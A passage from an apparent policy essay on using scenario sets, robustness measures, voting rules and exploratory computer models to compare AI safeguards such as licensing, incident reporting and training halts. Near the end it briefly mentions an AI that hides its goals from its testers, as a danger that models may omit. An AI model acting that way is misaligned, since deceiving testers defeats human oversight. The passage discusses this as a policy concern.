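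The sets also share some judges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised both CFG and the British office, and Cass-Beggs was one of CFG's experts. So when a future is judged plausible in more than one of these sets, the agreement is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it independently.

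The claim that a set of plausible futures is neutral is hard to defend, though that doesn't make a single forecast a better starting point. The organisers have replaced a dispute about probabilities with a series of smaller decisions about what to include, and most participants never see those decisions.

### Letting participants add futures

One remedy is to let participants add futures until the set includes roughly what each of them expects. The British set would need at least three more: AI that stalls at about today's level, superhuman AI that stays under control, and AI that kills most people.

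Each future added to the set takes time to discuss. If members spent ten minutes on how one safeguard would fare in one future, discussing five safeguards would take a little over four hours for five futures and nearly seven for eight. The Ottawa workshop needed a full day for five scenarios, and its participants included security and AI professionals who had received a background paper beforehand. Members of the public would probably need longer for the same material.

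Somebody also has to write each new future in enough detail that others can test a policy in it. CFG spent eight months on its set, and some of its experts could not take part fully because it took so much time. During those months, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released strong open-weight models, and the team had to add a new ending to one scenario. An assembly that adds a few futures to an existing set would have much less work, but it would still depend on experts to write them between meetings.

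A larger set of futures is also harder to understand and compare. CFG aimed for about ten to avoid overwhelming its readers, who were mostly policymakers. Each British scenario comes with six scores and several pages of text, and members would have to remember how eight scenarios differ while also thinking about the safeguards. Some would probably rely on the two or three most vivid stories, which may be the most frightening.

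An open set of futures can be abused, as an open list of options can. A camp could add several versions of the future it fears, so that the safeguard it favours succeeds in most of the set. Organisers could limit each camp to one or two additions. They could also ask members to look at the conditions in which a safeguard fails instead of counting the futures in which it succeeds. A limit requires someone to decide what counts as a camp, but that is easier than deciding the odds.

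Organisers can keep some of the benefit in less time by publishing the combinations they discarded and their reasons, as CFG did with its rules. Members could then restore a future they think the organisers were wrong to remove, without reading all the others. Organisers could also divide the set among small groups, each of which examines two or three futures and reports to the rest. This saves hours, but most members would then have to judge a safeguard partly on other people's accounts of futures they had not discussed.

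## How safeguards are compared across futures

Analysts score every safeguard in every future, which gives each safeguard a row of results, usually good in some futures and poor in others. One way for a group to compare whole rows is to use a measure of robustness, a formula that turns each row into a single number. Planners have used more than ten such formulas, and the policy that ranks first under one often doesn't under another.

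The table below gives invented scores for three safeguards in three futures, from 0 to 100, where 100 is best. Each score combines everything the group cares about, from deaths to delayed products. A group that wanted to consider these separately could make a table for each.

| Safeguard | Slow progress | Continued progress with wide misuse | Fast progress with systems hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
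| Incident reporting | 90 | 55 | 10 |
| Licensing, with tests before release | 75 | 75 | 40 |
| Halt on training above a threshold | 45 | 60 | 70 |

In the first future, a halt gives up many benefits and prevents little harm. In the third, the regulator mostly receives incident reports about disasters that have already happened, while a halt stops companies from training the most dangerous systems.

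### Four measures of robustness

In the formulas below, u(a, s) is the score of safeguard a in future s, n is the number of futures, and T is a minimum standard that the group sets.

| Measure | Formula | The group picks the safeguard with |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (maximin) | W(a) = the lowest u(a, s) over all futures s | the highest W |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | R(a) = the largest value, over all futures s, of [best score any safeguard gets in s − u(a, s)] | the lowest R |
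| Meeting a standard (satisficing) | N(a) = the number of futures s in which u(a, s) ≥ T | the highest N |
| Plain average | A(a) = [u(a, 1) + u(a, 2) + … + u(a, n)] ÷ n | the highest A |

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case rule in 1950, and Leonard Savage proposed the regret rule a year later. The plain average goes back to Laplace's idea that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to think one is likelier than another. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

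Three of the four measures need no standard, and for the invented scores they give these results:

| Safeguard | Worst score | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 10 | 60 | 51.7 |
| Licensing | 40 | 30 | 63.3 |
| Halt | 45 | 45 | 58.3 |

A policy's regret in each future is the gap between its score and the best score there, which is 90, 75 and 70 in the three futures. Licensing falls short by 15, 0 and 30 points, so its largest regret is 30. The largest regret for reporting is 60, when it trails the halt in the third future, and the largest for the halt is 45, when it trails reporting in the first. A group that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would therefore choose licensing, which also has the highest average score.

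A group that judges by the worst case would choose the halt, whose lowest score is 45, over licensing, whose lowest score is 40. The halt scores lowest when progress is slow and the halt turns out to be needless, while licensing scores lowest when systems are hard to control. The group would make the same choice even if all its members gave the third future a one-in-a-million chance, as long as that future stayed in the set.

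Under the satisficing measure, the safeguard that meets a chosen standard in the most futures wins, so the result depends on the standard. At a standard of 80, reporting wins because it passes in one future and the others pass in none. At 70, licensing wins because it passes in two futures and the others pass in one each. At 50, all three pass in two futures and tie. At 45, the halt wins because it passes in every future. A chairperson who knew the scores could get any of the three safeguards chosen by proposing the right standard.

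Like any threshold, the standard also treats small and large failures alike. The average distinguishes them, but it lets a good result in one future make up for a terrible one in another. A group may not accept that trade-off if the terrible result is permanent.

### How often the choice of measure matters

Real planning cases are a better guide to how much the choice of measure matters than invented scores, which anyone can pick to make the measures diverge. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, studied water supply in the Research Triangle, a region of North Carolina. They varied several of the analysts' choices, including where the options come from, which futures to sample and how to measure robustness. Different choices led to substantially different plans, and some common definitions of robustness had undesired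 effects on how the plans ranked. For this case, they recommended a satisficing measure with several standards, worked out carefully with the stakeholders.

Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti studied Lake Como in Italy in 2016. The lake's operators store snowmelt in spring to supply downstream farmers in summer, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the city of Como. They produced 19 rules for releasing water and compared them over 28 climate scenarios, using the worst case, the largest regret, the average and two measures that take the best case into account. According to McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, Giuliani and Castelletti concluded that planners need a measure that fits their preferences, because otherwise they may underestimate how well the system can perform.

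McPhail and colleagues, who included Giuliani and Castelletti, then asked how often different measures put two options in the same order. They used the Lake Como case and two others. One was the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, with 72 plans for building desalination plants, rainwater tanks and similar works, tested over 125 scenarios. The other was the Waas, a hypothetical river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta, with 11 flood-protection plans tested over 3,000 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of pairs of options that two measures ranked the same way.

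| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

The three measures mostly agree, but in Adelaide the worst-case measure disagrees with the other two. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, meaning that supply fell short of demand in every year. Those plans were therefore equally bad by the worst-case measure, however well they did in other scenarios.

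The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose someone adds a fourth future to the invented example, in which AI kills everyone whatever the government does, and all three safeguards score 0. The safeguards now tie on their worst case, so the group has lost its reason to prefer the halt. The other measures still rank the safeguards in the same order, because the new future adds no regret to any of them and averaging over four futures instead of three lowers every average in the same proportion.

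High agreement does not guarantee that two measures rank the same plan first. With 72 plans there are 2,556 pairs, so even 95% agreement leaves nearly 130 pairs in a different order, and one of these may include the top plan. The comparison covered ten measures, but not the number of futures in which a plan meets a standard. Some of the ten measure how unevenly a plan performs, and these can rank plans in almost the reverse order of the others. In the Adelaide case, one of them agreed with the average on only 9% of pairs.

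In an earlier comparison by Robert Lempert and Myles Collins in 2007, however, maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle and minimising regret all gave similar results, according to McPhail and colleagues, though some of these approaches suited certain audiences better. How much the choice of measure matters seems to depend on the case. If one option beats another in nearly every future, it will rank higher under most measures. The choice matters most when each option does well where the others do badly, as in the invented example. Disputes over AI safeguards are probably of this kind, since a halt is most useful in the futures where reporting is least useful.

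McPhail and colleagues also suggest how to choose a measure. They recommend counting the futures in which an option meets a hard requirement, such as a city never running out of water. If planners worry about building expensive infrastructure that turns out not to be needed, they recommend regret. They expect people to put more weight on the bad scenarios when failure would be severe. This advice is sensible, but it gives conflicting answers for AI. Preventing a catastrophe looks like a hard requirement, which favors counting futures, but a needless halt looks like an expensive desalination plant that stands idle, which favors regret. Members of the same assembly could reasonably start from either concern.

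### An option that nobody chooses can change the result

Suppose an assembly using the regret rule is about to recommend licensing. A member proposes adding a total ban on advanced AI to the comparison. The ban scores 30 in the slow future, 40 in the misuse future and 95 in the future where systems are hard to control. This raises the best score in the third future from 70 to 95, so every other safeguard falls further short there.

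| Safeguard | Largest regret among three options | Largest regret with the ban added |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 60 | 85 |
| Licensing | 30 | 55 |
| Halt | 45 | 45 |
| Total ban | – | 60 |

Adding the ban raises licensing's largest regret from 30 to 55. The halt's largest regret stays at 45 because it still falls furthest short in the slow future, where the ban does even worse. The assembly would now choose the halt, even though the ban ranks third and nobody has learned anything new about licensing or the halt.

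This is menu dependence, where the order of two options depends on which other options are on the list. The other three measures do not have this problem. The ban has a worst score of 30 and an average of 55, and adding it does not change the order of the first three safeguards. At a standard of 70, the ban passes in one future, and licensing still ranks first because it passes in two.

In an assembly, menu dependence gives power to whoever controls the list of options. A member who wants a halt would only have to persuade the others that a ban belongs on the list, not that it is a good idea. An opponent could make licensing the choice again by arguing that a ban is too unrealistic to list. Protecting members' right to add options is otherwise a good safeguard against biased organisers, but it makes it easier to add an option just to change the result.

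Adding the ban made the halt win under the regret rule, but it can make the halt lose if the members simply vote. Suppose there are 100 members, and 25 expect slow progress, 35 expect misuse and 40 expect systems that are hard to control. Each member judges the safeguards by their scores in the future that member expects. If each has one vote, the halt wins with 40 votes, ahead of licensing with 35 and reporting with 25. Now suppose the ban is added, and 25 of the halt's supporters switch to it while the other 15 stay because they think no parliament would pass it. Licensing then wins with 35 votes.

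The organisers could instead use approval voting, in which members raise a hand for every safeguard they find acceptable. If members accept anything that scores at least 70 in the future they expect, licensing gets 60 votes, the halt 40 and reporting 25. If the ban is added, it gets 40 votes and licensing still wins. Approval voting protects the result from extra options, but it does not remove the dispute over the odds, because the number of members who expect each future takes the place of a probability. If 65 members instead of 40 expected systems that are hard to control, the halt would beat licensing by 65 to 35.

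### The case for "good enough"

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) use the same contrast between voting systems to defend robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the option that gives a satisfactory result over the widest range of possibilities. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) had already proposed this rule as a standard of rational choice in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, arguing that trying to get the best expected outcome may be self-deceptive when nobody knows the probabilities well.

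Mogensen and Thorstad treat each estimate of the odds that the evidence leaves open as a voter on a committee. One possible rule, from the management scientist Martin Starr, is to choose the option that the most voters rank first. If 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if someone splits the combined policy into one version with generous subsidies and another with smaller ones, its supporters may divide 30–30, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is good enough, so most of those who approve one version would approve the other, and splitting the policy does no damage.

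Mogensen and Thorstad want a rule to meet a condition that comes from the economist Amartya Sen. If an option wins from a long list, it should also win from any shorter list that still includes it. The regret rule fails this condition in the invented example, because the halt wins when the ban is on the list and loses when it isn't. Robust satisficing meets the condition as long as the standard is a number that does not change with the list. They think the condition is especially important for policy because people can divide options up as they like. For example, a licensing law could appear on the list as one option or as ten versions with different fees.

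Mogensen and Thorstad criticise robust decision-making as well as defending it. Its developers usually define a robust policy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on what counts as small. They would replace regret with an absolute standard, which they say also fits catastrophes better. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that no policy could have prevented it, whereas the regret would be zero.

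Lempert, Popper and Bankes justified using regret on the grounds that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad consider menu dependence the more serious problem. Regret seems a fair test for a minister, since any inquiry after a disaster would ask what else the government could have done. It seems a worse test for an assembly whose members can add options during the process.

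A fixed standard has its own problem, because someone has to choose the number. In the invented example, choosing 45, 70 or 80 decides which safeguard wins, and Mogensen and Thorstad's argument gives no reason to prefer any of these numbers. An assembly could set its standard before members see any scores, so that they don't know which safeguard it helps. But they might then choose a number that every safeguard meets, or that none does.

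Mogensen and Thorstad conclude only that robust satisficing deserves more study. Approval voting may be better than one vote each, but other voting systems, including some that don't use a standard, might be better still. Robust satisficing also has no record of success, since the policies in question take decades to play out, so its appeal has to come mainly from whether it seems reasonable.

### Probabilities by the back door

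The main alternative to all these measures is expected utility, the sum of an option's scores across futures, each multiplied by the probability of that future: E(a) = p₁u(a, 1) + p₂u(a, 2) + … + pₙu(a, n), where the probabilities sum to 1. The option with the highest total ranks first.

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities, but he still recommends using a best guess: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a policy chosen this way may be brittle, and even catastrophic under other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out.

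Supporters of expected utility can answer that the alternatives also use probabilities, only implicitly. Ranking safeguards by the number of futures in which they meet a standard gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, if every future is equally likely, a pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0. At a standard of 70, licensing passes in two futures out of three, which is equivalent to giving it a two-thirds chance of success.

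Splitting a future in two shows how the futures are weighted. Suppose the organisers replace the third future with two versions, one in which a company loses control of its systems and one in which a government does, and every safeguard keeps the same scores in both. The halt now meets a standard of 70 in two futures, which ties it with licensing, and it has the highest average, at 61.25 against 57.5 for licensing. Describing uncontrollable AI in more detail has effectively raised its weight from a third to a half. The worst scores and the largest regrets stay the same because the repeated column contains no new scores. A group that uses averages or counts therefore needs to check how the futures are divided, while one that uses regret needs to check which options are included.

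Robust satisficing can avoid weighting every future equally if analysts test each safeguard against several estimates of the odds. Suppose a sceptic gives the three futures probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and a worried member gives them 20%, 20% and 60%. The expected scores are as follows.

| Safeguard | Sceptic's estimate | Worried member's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 78.5 | 35 |
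| Licensing | 71.5 | 54 |
| Halt | 49 | 63 |

Neither member would rank licensing first, but it is the only safeguard that scores at least 50 on both estimates. If the standard is raised to 60, licensing loses this advantage because each safeguard passes on only one estimate.

Savage raised an objection that also applies to this version. If someone gives weights to several estimates, the weights and estimates combine into a single probability. A person who gave equal weight to the sceptic's 10% and the worried member's 60% would be acting as though the third future had a 35% chance. Counting the estimates under which a safeguard passes seems to assign such weights, and so to assume the single agreed probability that the method was meant to avoid.

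Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer to the objection, which assumes that one estimate in the set is correct and that people don't know which. If the evidence is too weak to support any single estimate, then none of them is correct, and a count of them is not a probability. They are not sure that this will persuade people, partly because writers on robust decision-making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that true ones exist. The answer also doesn't help a group that counts futures, because exactly one future will come about.

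An assembly can also answer without relying on the theory of probability. The two estimates belong to different people, so counting both is more like counting votes than describing one person's uncertain beliefs, and no member has to average them. But an assembly that chose licensing on these grounds would be choosing it because both sides can accept it. That is a political reason, and an expected-utility theorist could still say that at least one side has the odds wrong. And if the most pessimistic estimate came from a single member with an extreme view, the others might not agree to give it as much weight as their own.

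### Showing several measures at once

Lempert and his colleagues have written that robust decision-making "does not determine the best strategy" and is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Participants can likewise see several measures together, provided the display doesn't hide the choice among them.

A group can first remove any option that does worse than another in every future. If voluntary incident reporting scored 80, 50 and 5, mandatory reporting would beat it in every future, and the group could drop the voluntary version without choosing a measure for comparing options. This step would not remove any of the three original safeguards.

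Members could next look at the full table of scores, with the safeguards in random order and no column for a total. Facilitators could pair the worst score with the question "How bad could it get?" and the largest regret with "How much better could we have done with another choice?" Someone who cares most about the first question can see why another member who cares about the second prefers a different safeguard.

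Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures of robustness on a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. They recommend using more than one measure, and found it especially useful to show a policy's average result separately from how widely its results vary. In the invented example, the gap between the best and worst scores is 80 points for reporting, 35 for licensing and 25 for the halt. A member could prefer licensing for its higher average, or prefer the halt because its scores vary less, even though its average is 5 points lower.

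For the satisficing measure, a display could show results across the whole range of standards instead of for a single one. The halt ranks first without a tie at standards from 41 to 45, licensing from 61 to 75, and reporting from 76 to 90. At other standards, policies tie for first. Members could mark the lowest score they would tolerate and see where it falls, and the group could see whether they disagree about the standard or about something else.

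It also helps to show how easily the results change. *rapid.robustness.analysis package*, the documentation for software for this kind of analysis, describes functions that recalculate the rankings with other measures or another set of futures and draw simple charts of the difference. An assembly could use something similar to remove the ban from the list, or merge two similar futures, and see whether the leading safeguard still ranks first.

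Some members will probably count how many measures each safeguard wins, which turns the display back into a ranking. Licensing wins on both regret and the average, so it would look like the clear favourite. But these two measures agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every case that McPhail and colleagues examined, so counting both partly counts the same evidence twice. Facilitators could discourage this by asking each member to name one safeguard and the result that mattered most in choosing it, for instance "the halt, because it never scores below 45". The assembly could then discuss those reasons before it votes.

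## How computer models find the conditions in which a policy fails

A group can compare three safeguards in three futures by reading a table. When there are five or ten uncertainties, each with a wide range of possible values, there are too many futures to read through, and a safeguard may fail only when two or three things go wrong together. In that case, analysts use a computer model to work out how each safeguard does in thousands of futures, and a search program to describe the futures in which it does badly.

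### What a model is for if it cannot predict

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, asked why some very large computer models work well while models built for policy often disappoint. Huge simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions succeed because engineers can compare their predictions with experiments. Nobody can test a combat model of World War III this way.

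Bankes thought that policy modellers went wrong by building models as if they could predict outcomes when they could not. He tells an invented story in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the ultimate combat simulation. Their experts include every detail that might matter, and the program grows to several million lines. The extra detail makes the model look realistic but no more accurate. The program is so cumbersome that analysts can run only a few cases, and nobody can check how far the results depend on the assumptions. Eventually they abandon it and start work on its successor.

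In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes proposed using models to explore possibilities as an alternative to using them for prediction. A single exploratory run supports only a conditional statement, such as "if small AI models catch up with large ones within six months, and other countries don't license developers, this licensing law prevents little harm". Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but is never the reason to believe it.

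### From ranges to marked failures

Scenario discovery is a way to find the conditions in which a policy fails. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe it as working backwards. Scenario planners usually write a few futures and then ask what would happen in each, while scenario discovery starts with many simulated futures and looks for the conditions that the bad ones share.

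Suppose analysts have a simple model of a licensing law with five uncertain inputs: how many months small models lag behind the largest, what share of the world's leading developers work under similar rules, how often tests miss a dangerous ability, how long licensing delays a product, and how much damage one misused model does. The analysts first choose a range for each input, such as 0 to 24 months for the lag. The ranges should be wide enough to include what each side in the dispute expects.

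They then have to choose which futures to simulate. Trying ten values of every input in every combination would take 100,000 runs for each policy. Latin hypercube sampling covers each input's range with far fewer runs. For 1,000 futures, the computer divides each range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from every slice, and combines the values of the different inputs at random. With four futures, for example, one would have a lag of 0 to 6 months, another 6 to 12, and so on. This spreads the runs evenly across each range but leaves most combinations untried.

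The analysts run every policy in the same 1,000 futures, so that no policy looks better because it faced easier ones. They then mark each run as a success or a failure, using a threshold the group has set.

Members may find it hard to agree on a single threshold for failure. One may care mostly about deaths and another about delayed medicines, so they would mark different runs as failures. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change using multidimensional scenario discovery* describes a method that sorts the runs on several measures at once, so users don't have to agree on one threshold or on how much weight each goal deserves. A simpler but slower solution is to repeat the search for each member's definition of failure and see whether the same conditions appear.

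### Drawing a box around the failures

Suppose licensing fails in 200 of the 1,000 runs. The analysts need a short description of those 200, and they would usually find one with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

PRIM starts with all 1,000 runs, of which 20% are failures. For each input, it tests removing the tenth of the runs with the lowest values and the tenth with the highest. With five inputs, this gives ten possible cuts, and PRIM makes the one that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining runs. That might mean dropping the 100 futures in which small models lag furthest behind, because licensing failed in only two of them. The remaining 900 runs contain 198 failures, or 22%. PRIM then repeats the step on those 900, and after 18 cuts about 150 runs are left. The method is "patient" because each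 cut is small, so one poor cut does little harm. Finally, PRIM checks whether putting any thin slices back would improve the result.

The outcome is a "box", a region defined by limits on a few inputs. In this example it might be the futures in which small models lag by less than eight months and fewer than 40% of leading developers work under similar rules. Two percentages show how well the box describes the failures:

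- Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

If the box holds 150 runs and 120 of them are failures, coverage is 120 ÷ 200 = 60% and density is 120 ÷ 150 = 80%. The other 80 failures are among the 850 runs outside the box.

A larger box usually has higher coverage but lower density, because it catches more failures but also more successes. Ter Horst and colleagues add interpretability as a criterion, since a box with two conditions is much easier to explain than one with six. Analysts generally look at a series of boxes and use their judgement to pick one.

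Density is a proportion of simulated runs, and it depends on the ranges the analysts chose for the other inputs. A density of 80% therefore doesn't mean that licensing has an 80% chance of failing if small models lag by less than eight months. If the analysts had allowed for much more damage from each misused model, the same box might have had a density of 95%.

### A search on real data

In 2010, Bryant and Lempert introduced many policy analysts to PRIM with a study of a proposal for the United States to get a quarter of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine inputs over 882 model runs and marked the 89 in which the policy was unusually expensive. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats their PRIM analysis on the same data.

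| Box | Conditions | Runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box PRIM reached | 6 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Box the analyst selected | 4 | 87 | 75% | 77% |
| Same box with one condition dropped | 3 | 95 | 76% | 72% |

Every run in the smallest box was expensive, but the box missed half the expensive futures and took six conditions to describe, so the analyst went back to an earlier, larger box with four conditions. A statistical test suggested that one of them, on the cost of making fuel from plant fibre, could be there by chance, and dropping it changed little. The remaining three conditions are that biomass is scarce, its fallback price is high, and demand for fuel hardly responds to price.

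This is useful for a minister to know, but a government that prepared only for the three conditions would be surprised in 21 of the 89 expensive futures. Those 21 lay outside the box, and a second search found no box that described them well enough.

The tutorial also tries Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which repeatedly splits the runs in two. It divides the same 882 runs into eight regions. The two densest regions together cover 83% of the expensive futures at a density of 57%. Their conditions also involve price and demand, but none of the eight regions depends on the total supply of biomass. So only a group that saw the PRIM result would learn that scarce biomass is part of the problem.

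PRIM and CART split the data on one input at a time. This suits conditions like "the lag is under eight months" but not a diagonal boundary, where a longer lag matters more if fewer countries join. Ter Horst and colleagues compared both with a method that can draw diagonal boundaries and found that the diagonal method did no better.

### A carbon tax with or without a subsidy

Lempert's 2019 chapter on robust decision-making applies the whole procedure to one policy question, whether governments should try to reduce greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, or both. Economic theory generally favours the tax because it lets each company find the cheapest way to cut its emissions, while subsidies have a mixed record.

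The analysis uses an agent-based model that Lempert and David Robalino published in 2000. Such models simulate many individual decision-makers and add up what they do. Here the agents are producers who choose among energy technologies with different emissions. The uncertain inputs include how much damage climate change does, how much the producers differ in what they want from a technology, whether new technologies get cheaper as more people use them, and how much producers learn from one another's experience. The last two matter because an early adopter can benefit others. If each new wind farm makes the next one cheaper, companies will build too few because they count only their own gains.

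Lempert and Robalino tested the tax alone and the tax combined with the subsidy under many sets of these assumptions. The tax alone does better when early adopters bring few benefits to others and climate damage is mild. The combination does better when producers differ widely and either technologies get cheaper with use or producers learn from one another. Someone with even modest expectations of such benefits, or of serious climate damage, should therefore favour adding the subsidy as a hedge.

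As with the Boston reservoirs, the parties then only have to judge whether any of a few conditions is likely enough to worry about. Someone confident that none of them holds can still reasonably oppose the subsidy.

### Regulation in a simulated AI race

The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a model that The Anh Han and co-authors published in 2020 to study when a race between AI developers calls for regulation. Two companies compete for a large prize, which goes to whichever finishes first. A company that takes safety precautions works at speed 1. One that skips them works at a higher speed, s, but with probability p suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains.

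If the prize is close, so that nothing else matters much, the arithmetic is short. Count each company's average gains per unit of time, as a fraction of what a careful company would earn if it won alone. Two careful companies each earn 1/2, because each wins half the time. Two careless ones each earn (1 − p)s/2, since they finish sooner but sometimes lose everything. Both are better off being careful if

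1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

The right-hand side is the fraction of its speed that a company loses by taking precautions. If skipping them would double its speed, that fraction is one half, and precautions are worth taking only when the risk of disaster is above 50%.

A company's earnings also depend on its rival's choice. A careful company that faces a careless one earns nothing, while the careless one earns (1 − p)s. If a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, it does better by being careful only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). Companies in the model copy strategies that earn more, so carefulness tends to spread above this second threshold and carelessness below it. Between the two thresholds, companies tend to race even though they would all gain from slowing down.

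| Speed of a careless company (s) | A rule requiring precautions does harm | The rule helps | Companies are careful anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | risk below 20% | 20–73% | above 73% |
| 1.5 | below 33% | 33–78% | above 78% |
| 2 | below 50% | 50–83% | above 83% |
| 3 | below 67% | 67–89% | above 89% |

Whether the rule is useful, harmful or unnecessary therefore depends on two numbers. When the prize is far off, however, Han and co-authors found that companies are too cautious in some conditions, and the group would gain if they took more risks. In a later version of the model, companies can promise to take precautions, and only those that break the promise are penalized. This kept most of the benefit of regulation without forcing everyone to take precautions when speed was worth more.

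These percentages are not estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. The basic model counts only the companies' gains, so a disaster wipes out the careless company's winnings but registers no harm to the public. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one company's disaster hurts its rivals, and the general pattern remained, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Including that harm would lower the first threshold, perhaps by a great deal, and the rule would help in many futures where the table shows it doing harm.

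The first threshold is still informative. A precaution that slows a company by 5% is worthwhile at any risk above 5%, and one that slows it by 1% is worthwhile at any risk above 1%. Part of the dispute over p can then become a dispute over how much precautions slow the work, which companies could measure.

Han and co-authors varied a few inputs and mapped the results. They did not set out to do a full robust decision analysis, which would have included asking stakeholders to set the goals, comparing a broad list of policies, and searching thousands of runs for the conditions in which a policy fails. They did not need to search because their model has only two main inputs, so the whole result fits on one chart. A model that also included open-weight releases, foreign developers and unreliable tests would need a search.

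### Proposals to build such models for AI governance

Max Reddel's two-part series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces these methods to researchers on AI governance. He recommends agent-based models in which companies, regulators, civil society groups and users each follow their own rules. Analysts would first look for futures in which current policy performs badly. A computer would then search those futures for combinations of measures that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, and analysts would test these combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. Reddel outlines two possible models, one of fairness in AI systems and one of existential risk, and calls them very rough and preliminary.

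A proposal posted online in 2026 discusses in more detail who would do the work. Its writer suggests a free base model that think tanks could adapt, a consultancy that adapts it for them, or, as a fallback, a new think tank. The examples are much more specific than Reddel's. If China blockades Taiwan, for instance, the consequences for AI depend on whether chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and what the Dutch government decides about exports of chip-making machines. The writer argues that combinations of such outcomes multiply too quickly for ordinary scenario planning.

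One risk listed in the proposal is that think tanks using the same base model may all make the same mistake, whereas separate plans would at least fail in different ways. Another is that AI companies could use a public model to predict what the think tanks will do and get ahead of them. The first risk applies equally to an assembly that borrows a ready-made model.

An earlier project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), mapped the hypotheses on which arguments about AI risk depend. Its members planned to turn the map into a model that would combine experts' estimates to calculate probabilities, such as the probability that transformative AI arrives by a given date or that a particular approach prevents a catastrophe. An exploratory analyst would instead keep the experts' estimates separate and look for those that, if changed, would change the choice of policy.

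In practice the difference may be small. MTAIR's members planned to let users replace the experts' numbers with their own. They also suggested using the model to see how the value of a line of safety research changes if hardware improves faster than expected. Someone could run a finished MTAIR model a thousand times with different inputs and search the results with PRIM. But people would use the output differently. If a model's estimate is a 12% chance of catastrophe, people will probably argue about that number.

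According to the 2026 proposal, exploratory modelling had no known applications in AI governance. Some researchers have asked language models to imagine the effects of AI policies, but the assumptions behind these simulations aren't written down, so analysts can't vary them one by one.

### Whether any model of AI is good enough

The main objection to these proposals is that nobody has a model of advanced AI worth running. Hydrologists can draw on records of rainfall and river levels, while modellers of AI would have to guess how companies and governments will behave around systems that don't exist yet. If those guesses are bad, running the model a thousand times may only make them look more scientific. Bankes also warned that models can give people an "illusion of analytic certainty" about problems they don't understand, or provide "scientific costume" for self-serving opinions.

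He replied that exploration requires less of a model than prediction does. A model with no forecasting value can show that a harmless-looking assumption has unexpected consequences. The race model does this, since many people would assume that requiring precautions can only help. A model can also provide a counterexample, even if nobody believes it describes the real world accurately. If licensing fails in some runs because small AI models catch up, its supporters have to explain why that won't happen or change the law.

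Waiting for a better model may not help. *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems* (Bankes, 2002) argues that for some systems, no model simpler than the system itself can accurately predict its behaviour in detail. A world economy full of companies, governments and AI agents that respond to one another is plausibly such a system.

A policy's failure in a model is usually better evidence than its success. Bankes hoped that analysts could find conclusions that hold in every plausible model, but he acknowledged that they can examine only some of the models. If licensing succeeds in all 1,000 runs, that shows it is safe from the problems the modellers thought of. If they left out an AI that hides its goals from the people testing it, the runs contain no information about that danger.

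Bankes also noted a strong tendency to model in detail whatever is easy to model and to ignore the rest. With AI, a licence that delays a product by four months is fairly easy to represent, and a system escaping human control is very hard to represent. A typical model would therefore measure the costs of safeguards better than the disasters they are meant to prevent, so strict safeguards would look worse than they are. Modellers could add a crude input for loss of control and give it a very wide range. But a halt would then do well wherever that input was high and badly wherever it was low, which the parties already knew.

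Computer models are probably most useful for intermediate safeguards, such as licensing and testing, which can fail in several ways that interact. Bankes's advice to build several small models, each designed for one question, instead of one large model meant to answer everything, also suits these policies. One model could cover the race between companies and another the spread of open-weight models. Small models are also easier for outsiders to understand.

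### What a lay group can check

If a model can't be tested against events, people have to judge how analysts use it. In *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), Bankes names three things to examine: the set of models that analysts explore, their strategy for sampling from that set, and their reasoning from results to conclusions. People without technical training can examine much of each.

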